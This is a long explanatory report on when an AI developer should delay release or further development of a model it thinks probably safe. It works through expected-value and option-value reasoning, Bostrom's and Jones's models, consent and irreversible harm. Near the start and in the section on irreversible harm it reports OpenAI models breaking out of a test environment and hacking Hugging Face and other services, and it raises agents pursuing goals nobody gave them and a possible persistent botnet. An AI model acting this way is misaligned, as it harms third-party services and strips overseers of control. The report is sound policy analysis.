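# When a developer should delay an AI system it believes is probably safe

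## The decision, its two possible errors and a worked example

A company that has built a new AI system must decide whether to sell access to everyone, let a few customers try it, keep it for its own staff, or leave it switched off. By then the company has usually tested the system and believes it is safe, but the tests have usually left some doubt. With most products such doubt is tolerable, because the maker can repair a fault or take the product off the market. But some AI systems may be able to do harm that nobody can repair, so their developers need a way to decide how much doubt is too much and whether waiting would help.

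This report is about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a huge set of numbers called the model's *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so it matters who has a copy.

### Release and continuation

A *release decision* is the choice to let people outside the company use a system, or to publish its weights. A *continuation decision* is the choice to keep training a system, use it inside the company, or start the next one.

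Many companies' early safety policies concentrated on release. The habit comes from ordinary products such as cars, which makers crash-test before sale because the danger falls mainly on the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, rejects this comparison because a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still secret. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model for their own ends, or an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) may pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR thought this last danger possible even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

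This was largely a forecast when METR published the post in January 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A month later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

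A developer can sensibly continue development but delay release. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), models the arrival of AI far beyond human ability and finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. METR identifies a drawback to this approach. If a company closes public access or stops internal use, the risk from that use ends, but the finished weights remain on its computers, where someone could steal them.

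### What "probably safe" leaves open

"Probably safe" describes only the probability of harm, but the decision to go ahead also depends on how much could be lost or gained. A 2% chance of rain is no reason to call off a picnic, but a 2% chance that a bridge will collapse under the next train is reason enough to stop the train, even though an engineer could truthfully call the bridge probably safe. The answer may change if the train is carrying people out of a burning town, because they gain much more by crossing.

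Developers can't require certainty before releasing a system, because they will never have it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to exactly zero. He also objects to picturing them as a throw of cosmic dice with fixed odds. On this view, the odds depend on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A risk estimate such as 2% therefore applies to one system after a certain amount of work. More work might lower the estimate, or might show that it was too low.

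### Two errors, each with victims

The developer can go wrong by releasing a system that turns out to be dangerous, or by holding back a system that was safe.

The victims of a dangerous release are easier to picture than the victims of a delay. An attacker might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, harming its patients, or someone might start a deadly epidemic that they could not have started without it. For delay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits, but that building it too fast is reckless.

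Bostrom emphasizes the harm of delay most strongly. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes, so a world that forgoes superintelligence is not safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during surgery but will die soon without it.

The daily death toll counts deaths that a fully successful superintelligence might prevent. Delaying one system for a few months forgoes an unknown and presumably far smaller part of that benefit, but the loss is still real. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists people who benefit when developers publish weights, including security teams who run the models on their own machines to find software flaws, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. These people go without those benefits for as long as a developer withholds a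 safe model.

People harmed by a delay, such as patients whom an earlier drug release would have saved, seldom know it and so rarely complain. Public blame therefore falls mostly on releases that go wrong, which pushes a company to delay, while the prospect of lost revenue pushes it to release. Neither pressure reflects which choice would do more harm.

Governments risk two similar errors when deciding whether to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to shape, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

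### What makes a harm irreversible

The two errors differ in how far the developer can correct them. If it has held back a safe system, it can release the system at any time. This stops the losses from growing, though it cannot undo those that are already permanent, such as the deaths of people the system could have saved. After a dangerous release, the developer may have no way to stop the harm from growing. *Irreversible harm* is harm that later action cannot undo at any acceptable cost.

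Publishing a model's weights is the clearest way for a developer to lose the ability to correct it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has stored the files can still keep, share and alter them. Malicious users can remove the safeguards by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, and the developer cannot make anyone accept a fix. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes open models, note that a developer can always publish a closed model's weights later but can never undo the publication. The developer also loses control over who has access and can no longer see what they do with the model. The effects cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats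 the misuse of open models as a shared international concern.

Theft has much the same result without the developer's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Thieves may also take the methods behind a model and use them to build their own. In either case, deleting the original model does not remove the capability from those who already have it.

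Mass death is irreversible, however people get access to the model that contributed to it. Switching off the model would not end an epidemic it had helped to start. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

In a *loss of control*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it, so people lack the means to correct the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to cause this. The Hugging Face incident did minimal damage, but it left Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults and greater ability could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked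 computers.

A developer may therefore be able to withdraw a system but not to undo the harm the system has caused.

| How far the system has gone | What the developer can withdraw | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | All further use | Stolen copies; harm already done to outsiders |
| Access for outsiders through an app or a programming interface | Everyone's access, within hours if need be | Whatever users have already learned, made or broken with it |
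| Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers | Access to the altered versions as well | The same |
| Published weights | Its own download page, and future versions | Every copy that others have saved, and whatever they do with it |

### Forms of delay

A developer has several options between full release and no release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists delay, restriction and additional mitigation alongside deployment as options a developer may compare.

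The simplest way to delay is to test for longer. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for further safety checks, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported. A developer can also limit access, either by keeping the weights private and running the model on its own computers, or by *staged release*, in which it gives the model to progressively larger groups and looks for faults before each expansion.

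Those measures postpone or narrow a release. For a continuation decision, the developer can pause training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in 2026 with part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The developer can also delay starting the next model, or finish a model and wait before using it internally. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

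These forms of delay yield different kinds of knowledge. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, in which wider use of a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which understanding improves with time while the scale of use stays the same. Staged release is mostly learning by doing. It can reveal faults that laboratory tests would not find, but it exposes some people to them. Longer testing in a closed environment exposes fewer people but postpones the benefits for everyone else.

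### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has finished a system and can release it now, release it after a three-month delay if it passes a test, or never release it. The outcomes are measured in arbitrary points of value to the world.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous | 2% |
| Immediate release of a safe system | +100 |
| Release of a dangerous system, now or later | −2,000 |
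| No release, ever | 0 |
| Release of a safe system after three months | +95 |
| Share of dangerous systems that the test flags | 80% |
| Share of safe systems that the test flags | 5% |

The developer withholds any system that the test flags, which yields 0. The test misses one dangerous system in five and flags one safe system in twenty. These numbers are illustrative, and other numbers could reverse the answer.

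The points in this example measure value to the world, not to the company, and the two can differ. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm may not bear the full harm it causes others, or may capture an outsized share of the gains, and in either case it will want to move faster than society should allow. Never releasing the system is set at zero as a reference point, which does not imply that all is well without it. Bostrom's heart patient is still ill at zero, and the 100 points the world does not receive represent the harm of leaving the illness untreated.

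The delay in this example can reveal danger but not remove it. A real developer might also spend the three months repairing the system, which would give it a further reason to wait. The example also leaves out rivals and any system that is neither safe nor disastrous. The loss of 2,000 points represents irreversible harm, so the developer cannot recover them by withdrawing the system if it proves dangerous after release.

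Four families of decision rule offer this developer a way to choose:

- Expected value rules multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total.
- Option value rules also count what it is worth to keep a choice open while the developer learns more.
- The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proven the harm, and in its stricter versions it requires the developer to show that going ahead is safe.
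- Robust rules are meant for *deep uncertainty*, a state in which nobody can defend a single set of probabilities, and they look for a choice with acceptable results across many probability estimates instead of the best result under one.

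## Expected value: release when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss

Insurers use expected values to set prices. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, the expected cost of fire is $300 per house a year, and an insurer that charges less will lose money. The expected value rule applies the same arithmetic to a release decision.

### The break-even probability

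In the worked example, immediate release has a 98% chance of gaining 100 points and a 2% chance of losing 2,000. Its expected value is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = +58. Never releasing is worth 0, so release is better under this rule.

The developer may doubt the figure of 2% and want to know how far wrong it could be before the answer changed. Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *G* the gain from releasing a safe system and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, both compared with never releasing. Release is better when

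(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

and the two sides are equal when

*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

This value of *p* is the *break-even probability*. In the example it is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. The developer only needs to know whether the risk is above or below that figure. At a risk of 6%, release would be worth −26 points, so the developer should delay the release.

The break-even probability of disaster depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss would be 20 times the gain, the break-even probability is 1 in 21.

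The formula compares release with never releasing, so it doesn't show when to release. If the developer waited three months and learned nothing, release would be worth 53.1 points instead of 58, because the benefits would arrive later and the risk would be the same. A delay has to make up for this loss, either by making the system safer or by teaching the developer something that could change the decision.

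### Whose losses count

The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to decide what goes into *L*. A company that considered only its own losses might stop at 200 points, since it cannot lose more than everything it owns. Someone who included the descendants whom a catastrophe would prevent from ever living might put the loss at 2,000,000. With the gain fixed at 100 points, the break-even probability changes enormously:

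| Losses counted | Size of the loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 200 | 33% |
| Those in the worked example | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| Those of future generations as well | 2,000,000 | 0.005% |

At a 2% risk, the expected value of release is +58 points in the second row and −39,902 in the third. So two people who agree on every technical fact, including the 2% risk, can still disagree about whether to release.

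The break-even probability also depends on what would happen without the system. Suppose the world would then lose 500 points, perhaps to an epidemic that only this system could help stop. Compared with that outcome, a safe release gains 600 points and a dangerous one loses 1,500, so the break-even probability rises to 600/2,100, or about 29%. The best-known recent argument for accepting large risks from AI has this form.

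### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom bases his case for haste on an analogy with a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. Without surgery, the patient's risk of death builds up over time, while an operation concentrates the risk in a single day. Whether and when to operate depends on how fast the disease is progressing and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of success times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of failure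 below about 97%.

This is the break-even formula again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The tolerable risk is so high because the gain is 34 times the loss, whereas in the worked example the loss is 20 times the gain. The result depends mostly on the length of the new lives. If success added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while researchers make the technology safer. In this version 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

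(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before launch, *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If that work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. If it removes half, the threshold drops to about 3%, since a little more waiting then buys a lot of safety. If it removes only 1%, the threshold is about 69%, and people facing even odds of extinction would do best to launch at once, because waiting would hardly improve the odds and many of them would die in the meantime.

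Under this formula, waiting makes sense at the worked example's 2% risk only if safety work removes at least about 70% of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 90% each year, the best delay is a little over three months.

The next refinement is a *discount rate*, which makes a year of life count for less the later it comes. Discounting shrinks the value of the extra centuries but hardly touches the value of the next few decades, so it favours a later launch. These are some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates with a discount rate of 3% a year:

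| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | No wait | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 75.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

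Most of these delays are short, but some depend heavily on how future life is valued. With a 50% risk and very slow safety progress, the best policy is to launch immediately if later years count in full, but to wait 29 years if they are discounted at 3%. If they are discounted at 3% and life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, the best policy is again to launch immediately. No experiment could determine which of these ways of valuing a life is right.

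Most people also don't value a life of 1,400 years 35 times as much as a life of 40. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each additional year somewhat less than the one before, using a rate from health economics research. This makes the optimal waits longer and immediate launch optimal in fewer cases, but the general pattern stays the same.

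Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice comes from a last change to his model, in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterward they can study the system directly and use its abilities to help them, so Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. A pause is therefore most valuable right after the system is finished, and in many of his scenarios the best length is between a few months and a few years.

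The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, which is plausible but still an assumption. It also depends on people continuing to die at today's rate. If medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years now.

None of this applies directly to a company selling a better coding agent. The 97% figure is for a technology that ends ageing. To use that figure, a developer would have to show that its own system offered gains on that scale and that a few months' delay would put those gains at risk.

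### Existing people or all future people

More than two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had used expected value to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. He began with the estimate that our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives, which seems to make speed the overriding goal.

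But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the usable future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future is a billion years long, 1% of it is 10 million years. He therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An *existential risk* is one that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit what it could become.) By this reasoning, a three-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by as little as one in four billion.

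The 2003 and 2026 papers differ because they count different people. The 2003 calculation gives a life that would begin a million years from now the same weight as one in progress, so the loss from extinction is so large that deaths during a delay barely affect the result. The 2026 paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of existing people. On this view, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years, while a long delay would deprive most of them of the far longer life that a successful launch would have given them, because they would die before the benefits arrived. Bostrom's 2003 paper anticipated this difference, concluding that someone who cares about existing people should put more weight on speed, balancing the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

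Even when future people count, a delay can be too long, because a war or an epidemic could wipe out humanity in the meantime. Suppose that such dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, that a successful superintelligence would end them, and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk from AI each year. Humanity is then most likely to survive if the developer launches when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, the threshold was about 19% when only existing people counted. For a system with a 2% risk, counting only existing people therefore favours launching immediately, while counting future people as well favours about seven more years of safety work.

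### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Even for people who ignore future generations, a small risk of extinction can be too high, depending on how much they want AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much of this risk a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

In his simpler model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% but brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. It should continue as long as

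yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of American life at about $250,000, so that value is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Economists measure this with the *curvature* of utility, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, and as people grow richer they have less to gain from another purchase and more to lose by dying.

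With γ at 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all at either value of γ, because 2 times 6 is more than 10.

The second model is closer to a release decision. Society chooses once, either to adopt the AI for good and face a single risk of extinction, or to continue with ordinary growth of 2% a year. It should adopt the AI if the chance of survival multiplied by survivors' well-being is greater than the well-being available without AI. Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk, another break-even probability, for an AI that delivers 10% growth and for one that delivers a *singularity*, here meaning immediate unlimited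 consumption. He also considers what happens if the AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer life can justify a larger one because, as Jones (2025) notes in later lecture slides, people can die from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. Jones and Bostrom both find that large risks can be worth taking for an AI that greatly extends life, and Jones adds that they are much harder to justify for an AI that mainly makes people richer.

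Weighting the future more heavily can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves the death rate, cutting the discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with γ at 3, because later generations would live longer too. In that calculation, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster indefinitely. In a simpler version without this faster growth, Jones still finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

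Jones's simpler model also leaves out growth that would happen without AI. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a post that extends Jones's work, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and finds that in one case the best period of use shrinks from 37 years to 15. He also models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In his other cases, the growth lost during the pause outweighs the added safety.

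The same method can be used to estimate how much to spend on safety. American agencies and economists commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that value, Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even without counting future generations. A calculation that favours releasing a system can therefore also favour spending heavily to make it safer first.

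### Objections to adding up lives

Bostrom's 97% figure has drawn much criticism. One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people now and giving the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. So would a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone lives of that length. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is even worse, because the 3% who survive the first option could have children and rebuild.

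Part of the answer is that the simple model gives the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, not the risk that anyone ought to accept. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Killing some people to benefit others is also morally different from exposing everyone to a shared danger. But if a fair lottery picked the victims, everyone would face the same 97% chance of death in both cases, and the remaining difference would be that the lottery leaves a few people alive for centuries after the rest have died. It is hard to see why the survival of those few should make extinction the better prospect.

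Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks. This objection applies more to life expectancy as a measure of value than to weighing outcomes by their probability. A developer who agrees with it can keep the break-even formula and enter a larger loss. If the loss in the worked example were 20,000 points instead of 2,000, the break-even probability would be 0.5%, and a 2% risk would be too high.

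The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and counts their well-being but ignores most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and concludes that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other, but this covers only relatives who already exist. Häggström suspects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question as crazy before naming a number. He offers no survey, and people who say they care about distant generations often do little for them. Still, if people alive today do want humanity to continue, a calculation made on their behalf should include that preference.

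### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives, and any sane passenger would refuse.

Expected value gives the same answer, since a 1% chance of losing 40 years shortens each passenger's life by nearly five months on average, while the jump saves only five minutes. The case is more troubling if one passenger is bleeding to death and the hospital is on the other side. The driver may then be right that jumping would save more life than it risks, but that does not entitle him to jump without asking the passengers.

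Bostrom's surgery comparison also leaves out consent, which surgeons get from their patients before operating. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning it. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes instead that nobody build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Majority approval would not entirely solve the problem, because the risks and benefits fall unevenly. Bostrom finds that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and Jones finds that the poor would accept larger gambles than the rich. A vote to wait would deny some dying people their only chance of a cure, while a vote to proceed would expose healthy young people to a danger they had rejected. A company also cannot hold a world referendum before each new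 model. The case for requiring consent is strongest when the possible harm reaches everybody and nobody can opt out, and much weaker when a system's faults would affect only the customers who chose to use it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A large enough possible loss can decide the result even when it is very unlikely. With a loss of 2,000,000 points, the developer in the worked example needs to be 99.995% sure that its system is safe. With a loss of a trillion points, a one-in-a-billion risk would forbid release. Few developers of any product could rule out a risk that small, so the rule would block harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

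Häggström distrusts this kind of reasoning, although it would often support his own caution. He cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He had already written in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such a calculation literally. The calculation could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now, if someone could link that sacrifice to a tiny change in the odds of extinction.

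Vast potential gains cause the same problem in the other direction. In Jones's model, if well-being has no ceiling, the chance of unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing and prefers values of γ above 1, which impose a ceiling. The ceiling keeps unlimited consumption from dominating the calculation, but it does not limit the number of future people who could lose their lives. To keep that number from dominating too, one would have to discount future lives or cap the total value of a population, and then explain why a person born later matters less.

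Another reply is to leave the distant future out because nobody can predict it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay opposed to slowing AI down, argues that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences, and that speculative benefits billions of years away should not justify serious harm to people alive today. This is persuasive for most policies, whose effects fade or mix with those of other events, but less so for extinction, because we can predict that no people would exist afterward.

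The probability is often the least reliable part of this calculation. A developer with good tests might defend an estimate of 2%, give or take a few percentage points, but it could not test whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million or one in a billion. If a catastrophe meant a loss of a billion points, the expected loss would be 1,000 points in the first case and one point in the second, so the decision would depend on a number the developer could not check.

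## Option value: wait when waiting will teach something that could change the choice

A developer can usually wait, learn more and then decide whether to release a system. The option value of keeping that choice open can make delay better even for a system that passes the break-even test.

### The forest and the farm

Economists first studied this problem in land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and information about its consequences will arrive later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

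Suppose some forested land would be worth 100 as a farm. Left as forest, it has an even chance of being worth 160, if its plants yield a valuable drug, or 20, if they don't. The forest's average value is 90, so clearing it is the better choice if the owner must decide today. But biologists will finish screening the plants next year. If they find the drug, an owner who has waited keeps a forest worth 160. If they find nothing, the owner clears the land a year late and loses one harvest, which leaves a farm worth 90. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 90 = 125, compared with 100 for clearing the land today.

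The simple comparison undervalues the forest because it assumes the owner must keep it forever, even after learning that it is nearly worthless. The biologists' news is useful only to an owner who has waited and can still clear the land, because a cleared forest cannot be brought back. On average, choosing the better option after the news is worth at least as much as choosing the option with the higher average value beforehand, and it is worth more whenever the news could change the choice.

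Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show algebraically that a decision-maker who ignores information that will arrive later always understates the advantage of preservation. They add that immediate development can still be right. If the farm were worth 200, the owner should clear the land today, because even discovering a drug worth 160 would not justify keeping the forest.

Companies face the same problem when they build factories, because they cannot get their money back if demand falls. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that a company should invest only if the expected return covers both the cost of the project and the value of being able to wait for better information. The simpler rule, to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost of the project, leaves out the value of waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility,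 Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had put the condition in terms of delay: a company should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Economists call this approach *real options*, by analogy with financial options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price.

### The worked example with a test

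In the worked example, release now is worth +58 points. If the developer waits three months and tests the system, it gains 95 points when the system is safe and passes the test, and loses 2,000 when the system is dangerous and the test misses it. Waiting is therefore worth

0.98 × 0.95 × 95 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 2,000 = about +80

Delay is the better choice by about 22 points, although the 2% risk is well below the break-even probability of 4.8%. The gain comes from the dangerous systems that the test catches, after subtracting what the delay and the false alarms cost:

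| Effect of waiting for the test | Points |
|---|---|
| Dangerous systems caught | +32.0 |
| Benefits of safe systems arriving three months late | −4.9 |
| Safe systems wrongly withheld | −4.7 |
| Net gain over release now | +22.4 |

The test is useful because its result changes how likely the system is to be dangerous. Imagine 10,000 systems like this one, of which 200 are dangerous. The test flags 160 of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, 490 of the safe ones. So 160 of the 650 flagged systems are dangerous, or about 25%. Of the 9,350 systems that pass, 40 are dangerous, or about 0.4%. The general formula for this calculation is *Bayes' rule*:

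chance of danger after a flag = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = about 25%

After three months a safe release is worth 95 points, so the break-even probability is 95/2,095, or about 4.5%. The probability is far higher than that for a flagged system and far lower for one that passes, so the developer should withhold a flagged system and release one that passes. About three in four flagged systems are safe, but the developer cannot tell which ones, and releasing a flagged system would lose about 420 points on average.

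The best choice depends on how risky the system seemed before the test:

| Risk before the test | Release now | Wait and test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | +94 | +89 | Release now |
| 2% | +58 | +80 | Wait |
| 6% | −26 | +61 | Wait |
| 20% | −320 | −8 | Never release |

Waiting is best when the initial risk is between about 0.6% and 18%. Below that range, the danger is too small to justify the delay. Above it, even a system that passed the test would be too dangerous to release. Under the simple comparison, a developer would release every system with a risk below 4.8% and abandon every system above it. A developer who accounts for option value would therefore wait on some systems it would otherwise have released, those between about 0.6% and 4.8%, and on some it would otherwise have abandoned, those between 4.8% and about 18%.

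The same reasoning shows when to stop testing. Once the system has passed, the remaining risk of 0.4% is too low to justify another three months of testing. The developer should therefore release it, even if a second test would be just as accurate and would make its mistakes independently of the first.

### When waiting is not worth it

If the developer learns nothing in the three months, waiting is worth only 53 points, less than releasing now. It is also worth 53 points if the test works but the developer would release the system whatever the result. A company that has promised its investors a launch date may be in this position. Waiting leaves it worse off because it has already given up the option of acting on the result.

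Waiting is also worse than releasing now if the developer can undo most of the harm. If withdrawing a dangerous system would limit the loss to 200 points, releasing now is worth 94. A flag would still raise the risk to 25%, but the break-even probability after three months would be 95/295, or about 32%, so the developer should release even a flagged system. Because the test can no longer change the choice, waiting is worth at most 89. A perfect test would raise that to 93, which is still less than the value of releasing now.

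Waiting can also lose more than it gains. In the example, it reduces the value of a safe release by 5 points. If it reduced that value by more than about 29 points, releasing now would be better. The loss might be that large if the system could help contain an epidemic that was already spreading.

More generally, option value justifies a delay only when:

- the developer is unsure whether the system is dangerous;
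- a dangerous release would be harder to correct than a needless delay;
- the developer will learn something during the delay;
- what it learns could change its choice, and it would act on bad news;
- the expected benefit of a better choice is greater than the cost of waiting.

These conditions can hold to different degrees. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that some effects fade on their own and that people can partly reverse others. It also warns that a delay may miss a key opportunity. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example from climate policy. Governments that postpone action avoid spending money they could never recover, but they allow warming that may also be permanent.

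Option value can matter less than the other numbers in the calculation. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Similarly, in the worked example, the test adds 22 points to the result, while counting the losses of future generations changes the value of releasing now by almost 40,000.

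### Expected value calculated over time

Option value is part of expected value, though people sometimes present it as an alternative or as an extra reason for caution to add at the end. Every figure in the waiting calculation is a probability multiplied by a gain or a loss, and the developer still picks the option with the highest total. The calculation differs only by including the decision the developer will make in three months, after it has seen the test result.

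In the worked example, learning raises the value of waiting from 53 points to 80. Economists call this difference of about 27 points the *quasi-option value*. A developer that has already calculated the 80 points should not add another 27 for prudence, because that would count the same benefit twice. The OECD quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who say that anyone who already plans ahead this way has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

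Option value therefore has the same weaknesses as expected value. The developer still has to decide whose losses count and defend its estimate of the risk. The developer also needs to know what share of dangerous systems the test catches and what share of safe systems it flags, and both are hard to measure for rare disasters.

### Why better information does not always favour caution

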